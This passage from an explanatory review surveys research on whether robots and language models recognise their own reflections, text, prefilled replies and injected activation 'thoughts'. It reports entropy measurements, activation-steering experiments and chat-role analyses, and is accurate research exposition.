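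Claude also claimed a colour before the mirror came into view in 13 of the 21 episodes with a mirror. Its first claim was right in at least nine of these 13, compared with about four expected from guessing. This suggests that the researchers' measure missed some moments when the mirror was visible, or that something else in the room revealed the colour. Either would make the measure of unsupported claims less reliable.

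The false statement about colour reduced Claude's successes from 19 to 3, although Claude looked at the mirror every time. GPT-5.1 succeeded 11 times both with and without it. So a model that does well with a mirror may still rely heavily on how its instructions describe it.

### Which reflection follows my actions?

The room with other robots comes closest to the problem of the two cursors. Several figures may appear in the mirror, and the model has to find the one that its own actions control. It could turn left, for example, and see which reflection turns with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a success rate of 0.714, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus with 0.667. Gemma4 26B scored only 0.190, even though it saw the mirror in 20 of its 21 episodes.

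Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that stronger models can sometimes identify their own reflection among others. But they scored the colour of the cube, not which reflection the model took for its own. If another robot had the same colour, a model could pick the wrong reflection and still get the right answer.

A model could also find itself without testing its actions. Anyone who looks straight into a flat mirror sees themselves in the middle of the view, so position alone may be enough. At each step, the models received a single still picture and a short text record of the previous step. A model could have compared how a reflection moved with what it had just done only by describing the earlier picture in words and passing that description on to itself, which the instructions never suggested.

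Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are another reason for caution. It succeeded in 15 episodes among other robots but only 9 alone with the mirror. If telling the reflections apart were the main difficulty, it should have done better alone. Part of the difference may come from finding the mirror at all, since it saw the mirror in 20 episodes with other robots present and in 16 without them. With only 21 episodes per version, chance could also account for much of the difference.

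In a better test, the researchers would ask the model to point out its reflection and would record whether it made test movements first. They could also add a differently coloured robot that copied the model's movements one step late. A model that relied on position or general resemblance might choose the copier, while one that tracked its own actions could detect the delay.

Ziliotto and colleagues also tried a cluttered room where objects partly hid the reflections. The best success rate there was 0.476, again for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers told the models only to explore and observe the other robots, and many never decided which colour they were. Newer models than these eight now exist and could perform quite differently.

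### Cause, body and agent

Both Nico and Stoytchev's robot arm mainly detect what they caused. They classify whatever moves with their motors as "self", which would include a stick held firmly in the hand. Stoytchev counts this as an advantage for robots that change their tools.

Chen and colleagues' robot identifies which of two visible bodies is its own, without working out what caused their movements. In the games in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, players must work out which agent they are, which people did well and the 2023 algorithms did not. In the basic mirror task, a model must work out what its body looks like once it has accepted that the reflection is its own. Only the version set in a room with other robots also requires the model to work out which agent it is, and the scores there don't show how often a model did this correctly.

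None of these systems had to recognise that another agent had a goal. Even Nico identifies other people only by whether something starts and stops moving independently of its own motors, so it could classify a clockwork toy as a person.

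## Language models and their own text

A language model receives its own output word for word as input, so it has an action-sensation loop. It works with *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, called the *context*, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

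The context also contains text from other sources. In a chat, formatting divides the context into system messages, which contain general instructions, user messages, which contain what a person types, and assistant messages, which contain the model's replies. People can also write the start of a reply and let the model continue it, which is called *prefilling*. All of this text reaches the model as the same kind of token, so a word itself doesn't show whether the model produced it.

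During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text that others wrote. Its predictions do not change that text, so it has no effects of its own to recognise. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant, usually by training it only on the assistant's side of conversations. Once people use it, the model reads a lot of its own writing. It could recognise this writing by checking whether it expected the words, whether they match what it was about to say, or whether they appear in an assistant message.

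### Uncertainty on its own text

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The entropy is 2.3 nats if a model splits its probability equally among ten tokens, and 0.06 nats if it gives one token 99% and another 1%.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the entropy of models' predictions was three to four times lower on text the models had generated themselves, called *on-policy* text, than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct showed a much larger gap, with a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. That comparison exaggerates the effect of authorship, because web pages also differ from chat replies in format and content.

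In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, and each model then read all the answers as assistant messages. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictably than the rest cannot explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. A version of Llama without post-training had nearly the same entropy on the post-trained Llama's answers as on the other models' answers.

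The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The three-to-fourfold difference therefore does not apply to the small models in this comparison.

To find out when the effect arises, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate example replies. *Direct preference optimization* makes the model more likely to give the preferred reply from each pair. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

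| Latest stage of training | Entropy on own text, in assistant messages | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Direct preference optimization | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower still | Lower still |

The effect appears before reinforcement learning, which is surprising because the two earlier stages do not train the model on text it is currently generating. G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may build on itself. Post-training makes a model more confident in assistant messages, so fewer tokens there are surprising, which makes the model more confident still. They don't have a complete explanation.

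### How surprise changes uncertainty

The *surprise* of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before reading it. When a model draws tokens from its own predictions, their average surprise equals the entropy H of those predictions. Text from another author is usually more surprising, because that author was drawing on different predictions. The difference S − H could therefore help a model recognise its own text, much as a comparator could help a person recognise their own movements.

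G. and Lindsey tested how this difference affects the next prediction. They held a context fixed, added one token and measured the new entropy. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite surprising ones, and found that

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here ΔH is the change in entropy, a is the model's sensitivity to unexpected surprise, and β is the relative change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. Suppose that H is 1 nat and a is 0.2. These values and the two values of β below are only illustrations:

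| Surprise of the added token | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 0.84 nats | 0.54 nats |
| 1 nat | 1.00 nat | 0.70 nats |
| 3 nats | 1.40 nats | 1.10 nats |

The sensitivity a was similar in a chat and on web text, and for the post-trained and pretrained models. But β was strongly negative only in the chat, where even a token of ordinary surprise made the model more certain. The chat measurements all came from the start of a reply, where the first word often determines how the rest continues. Part of the drop may therefore come from the position rather than the chat format.

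G. and Lindsey also changed the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. When they shifted activations in the direction associated with high surprise, the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next prediction rose, and the opposite shift lowered it. Surprise therefore helps cause the change in entropy. But the equation has no term for who wrote the text, so entropy would fall in the same way if a person typed the words the model expected.

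### Familiar words from other authors

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does not claim to have written a text just because the text is easy to predict, as the Declaration of Independence is for a model that has read it many times. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the model whether it had written various short texts. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries of news articles, but a probability near zero for famous texts, although their entropy was very low.

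G. had the model write summaries as a librarian, a pirate and other characters, and then asked it in its ordinary role whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although it had written both. It was also confident that it had written summaries that came from its pretrained version. Its answers track whether a text sounds like the Assistant, the character that post-training gives it, more closely than whether it produced the text.

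*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also finds that predictability is an unreliable clue. It uses *perplexity*, which is higher for less predictable text, to separate models' summaries from human ones. For Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own, so a rule that assigned the more predictable text to the model would usually have been wrong. Classifiers trained on the models' activations did better than perplexity.

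A classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use in its answers. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), models can pick out their own text when it is shown beside someone else's, but do badly when shown a single text and asked whether they wrote it, even though their activations distinguish their own text from others'. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested scored below a 90% baseline on such yes-or-no questions, and that they did little better than chance at naming which of ten models had written a text. If each of the ten wrote an equal share, a model could reach 90% on the yes-or-no questions by always answering "no".

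These results are consistent with Llama's good performance in G.'s experiment. A model can tell its own summary from a journalist's more easily than from another model's, because many assistants write alike. All these tests also use finished texts outside the conversation in which the model wrote them, so the model has no record of what it was about to say.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model compares its words with an earlier plan. The user asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

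A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. It could also check what it had been about to say, because models keep activations from earlier tokens and use them to process later ones. To test which it was doing, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model now often accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

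Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The pattern for the inserted word reduced denials more than the pattern for an unrelated word did, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Adding the pattern after the inserted reply had no similar effect. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, though many others showed it to some degree.

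This resembles Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the cursor and the word "swan". In both cases, a thought that someone else supplied became evidence of an intention. The language model's case is clearer in one respect, because the model certainly did not produce the word "bread".

But the added pattern might have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, in which case "bread" would be a sensible answer whatever the model had planned. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so it probably did not misread the words, but it could still have associated them with bread. The experiment does show that the verdict depends on the model's earlier activations and not only on the visible text.

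### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the user told the model that a researcher might put a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on where they added the concept, Qwen reported a thought in up to 54% of the trials with usable answers, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

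Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, or stages of the model's processing, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it did better, at one strength of the intervention it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

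Detecting only that something was unusual could explain why models disown "bread", but not why they accept it after the bread pattern is added to their activations. A model that detected only unusualness should disown the word at least as often when its activations contain an extra disturbance. Lindsey's unrelated-word control therefore suggests that the comparison uses content, even if the model cannot always report that content when asked.

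There is also more direct evidence that content can be available. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters earlier in a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. With the prompt that worked best, the model's intermediate predictions picked the right concept from a list 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a test does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to mention it.

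The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a model whether they had added a concept to its activations, the probability of a correct "yes" rose from 0.3% with no further information to 39.9% after a document explaining how a model could know. The probability of a false "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. But the same document made a Llama model less accurate. A single failure to report an earlier state is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use that state.

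### Changing the stored topic

Lindsey changed the model's activations without changing the inserted word. G. and Lindsey tried something similar with whole topics. They asked Llama to think of something from one of eight categories, such as a food or a sport, and explain why it was interesting. Across 50 answers to each question, the post-trained model repeated the same few topics much more than its pretrained version did.

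They then started the model's reply for it, on a different topic. After the opening "Haggis is", for example, the model had higher entropy over the rest of its reply when the question was "Think of a food" than when it was "Describe haggis". This happened in all eight categories, which fits the idea that the opening conflicted with a topic the model had already selected. The effect was reversed in the pretrained model, perhaps because the opening about haggis narrowed the possible answers to an open-ended question.

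In a further test, instructions told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked for a verdict at the end. G. and Lindsey left the reply unchanged but replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a more specific one:

| What the model had written about | Question in the stored activations | Usual verdict | Verdict after the swap |
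|---|---|---|---|
| A food of its own choice | "Describe haggis" instead of "Think of a food" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Haggis, because of the inserted opening | "Describe haggis" instead of "Think of a food" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The swap produced a false report of prefilling in all eight categories, though the researchers tried it at several points in the reply and counted a category as a success if the swap worked at any of them. They tested the reverse swap in the five categories where the model reliably detected short openings. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, initially between 0.56 and 0.99, fell below 0.01 in four of these categories and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

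The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer, just before the model began its analysis, so the model seems to make the comparison when it has to give a verdict rather than while it is writing. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions that track surprise and entropy and a part along all other directions. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the whole effect. On this task, the model's report did not depend on the mechanism that changes its uncertainty.

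That separation may not hold for every report about authorship. In G.'s experiment with summaries, shifting activations along a direction related to entropy moved the model from claiming almost all text as its own, including human-written text, to claiming almost none. The tasks differ, because a model given a summary to judge has no stored topic for it and may have to rely on how familiar the text seems.

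A more serious difficulty is that the swap changes the stored question as well as any plan. A reply about pizza looks wrong when someone has asked for a description of haggis, whatever the writer intended. Similarly, "Haggis is" looks like the natural start of an answer to "Describe haggis". The model could therefore reach its verdict by comparing the reply with the question. A better test would change the topic the model had selected while leaving its representation of the question intact. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" comes closer to this, because the user's request stayed the same.

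Style is another possible clue. The instructions told the model to look for unusual phrasing, an abrupt change of style or an opening that didn't sound like its own voice. In one example, the model correctly judged that its opening was prefilled, explaining that the first sentence was more poetic than usual. The swap shows that style can't be the only clue, since the verdict changed while the reply's wording stayed the same. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a question that lists no such signs and requires an immediate "me" or "not me", which at least avoids suggesting how the model should decide.

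### A message labelled "assistant"

Chat formatting offers a much simpler clue, because it marks which messages belong to the assistant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this clue alone by writing 150 short, neutral texts and presenting each one as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. Since the wording didn't change, any difference in how a model treated the texts had to come from the role and its formatting.

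For each layer, Li and colleagues measured how far apart the activations for the three versions were. In their notation, D is a distance and A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system:

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS)/2]

Suppose the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each. Then R_A is 1/4, and the corresponding ratio for each of the other two roles is 4/2.5, or 1.6. The small R_A means that the assistant version stands apart from the other two. Li and colleagues counted a model as having a *self-index* if this happened for at least 80% of the test texts at some layer beyond the first third of the model's layers.

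They then asked each model who had written the message: the model, the user or the system. A model counted as recognising its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the others. The results for 25 open models were:

| | Recognises its messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 | 6 |
| Has no self-index | 0 | 12 |

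If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of all seven models being among the 13 with a self-index would be about 0.004. But we should expect some link, because a model can't answer differently for assistant messages unless something inside it differs.

The better evidence comes from changing the activations. Li and colleagues selected the eight directions at each layer along which assistant and user messages differed most. In seven tests covering six models, they replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with those of a user message. The models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse change made them more likely to claim a user message, though this effect varied widely in size. After either change, the models could still find a number in the message and multiply two others, so the changes had not simply damaged their ability to read or calculate.

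The label also affected what models did when they weren't asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of a message claimed to have chosen a secret number. The model should wait for guesses if it was an assistant message and guess if it was a user message. In the models that could play the game, changing the same directions could switch the model's role.

The researchers wrote all the texts, so a model that answered "you" was right about the message's role but wrong about who had written it. The self-index therefore doesn't detect what a model controlled or wrote. It resembles the labels that Anderson and Perlis's rescue robots needed to track which robot each shared belief was about. In an ordinary conversation, such a label is a good guide to who wrote a message, because the program around the model normally puts the model's replies in assistant messages.

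Some of the self-index may also come from minor formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's usual template puts an empty reasoning section in assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed it, the model's probability of answering "you" without reasoning first fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the self-index remained at only nine early layers. When allowed to reason first, the model still answered "you" for 63% of assistant messages. Message order matters too, since Gemma-4-31B recognised assistant messages that followed a user's request but not those that opened a conversation.

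### "I would have said this" and "I said this"

A person who remembers planning to say something has a record formed at the time. A language model's records are different, because the model computes essentially the same activations for a text whether it generated the text or somebody pasted it in. Its stored predictions therefore show what it *would* have said at each point. If a person happened to type exactly the reply the model would have given, the model could not tell from its activations who wrote it. Two copies of one model should likewise claim each other's replies as their own.

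The philosopher Daria Zakharova raises a related objection in *Missing the Subject*. The paper discusses an experiment in which a model reads its own reply and estimates its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model can do this from the style of the text, but another reader could do the same, and the model could judge someone else's text in the same way. Even if the model correctly judges that some model has a high temperature, this doesn't settle whether it is that model.

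This objection clearly applies to recognition by style. Llama, for example, claimed text written by its pretrained version. Stored activations are less public, because someone who reads only the conversation does not see them. But they still don't rule out mistakes about authorship. A copy of the model could reconstruct them, and Lindsey's models accepted a word they had not chosen. People also make mistakes about whether they produced a thought or movement, so this weakness is not unique to language models.

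Zakharova also argues that self-monitoring is not introspection. A network of thermostats can measure the temperature of every room in a house, adjust the heating and send reports to the owner's phone, but nobody would call this introspection. Lindsey's own definition requires more than self-monitoring. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely put the state into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition, and that models usually fail to introspect.

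Zakharova also claims that language models lack a lasting subject who could introspect. In her view, a chat history that a model rereads at each step is an external record, not the psychological continuity that a person has. This is a good reason to doubt that "I wrote that" means the same for a model as for a person. But a system doesn't need a lasting subject to sort its own text from other text, just as a cricket doesn't need one to dampen its hearing while it sings.

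### Is a stored topic an intention?

Lindsey calls a model's predictions of the assistant's next words its "intentions", because the program draws those words from the predictions. In ordinary prediction, an unexpected word means the prediction was wrong. When a model says "bread" was an accident, it treats the word as the mistake, just as the purchase is the mistake when Anscombe's shopper comes home with the wrong item. But the user had offered "accident" as one of two answers, so the model's reply is weak evidence that it holds its words to a standard.

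An intention must also guide the agent towards what it represents. If a model usually chooses pizza when somebody asks for a food, it may just have a strong habit, and its repeated answers don't show when, or whether, it settled on pizza in a particular conversation. G. and Lindsey mention better evidence from earlier work, in which Claude settled on the word that would end a line of verse before it wrote the words leading up to it. A state does much of what a short-term intention does if it represents the end of a line and shapes the earlier words.

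The stored topics have not passed a comparable test. Powers's test for a controlled variable would be to disturb the topic and see whether the model resists. If the words "Haggis is" were inserted, a model with a goal of discussing pizza might return to pizza. If it instead continued about haggis, but with less certainty about each next word, its stored topic would be closer to an expectation than to an intention. G. and Lindsey measured the uncertainty but did not report whether the model tried to return to its own topic.
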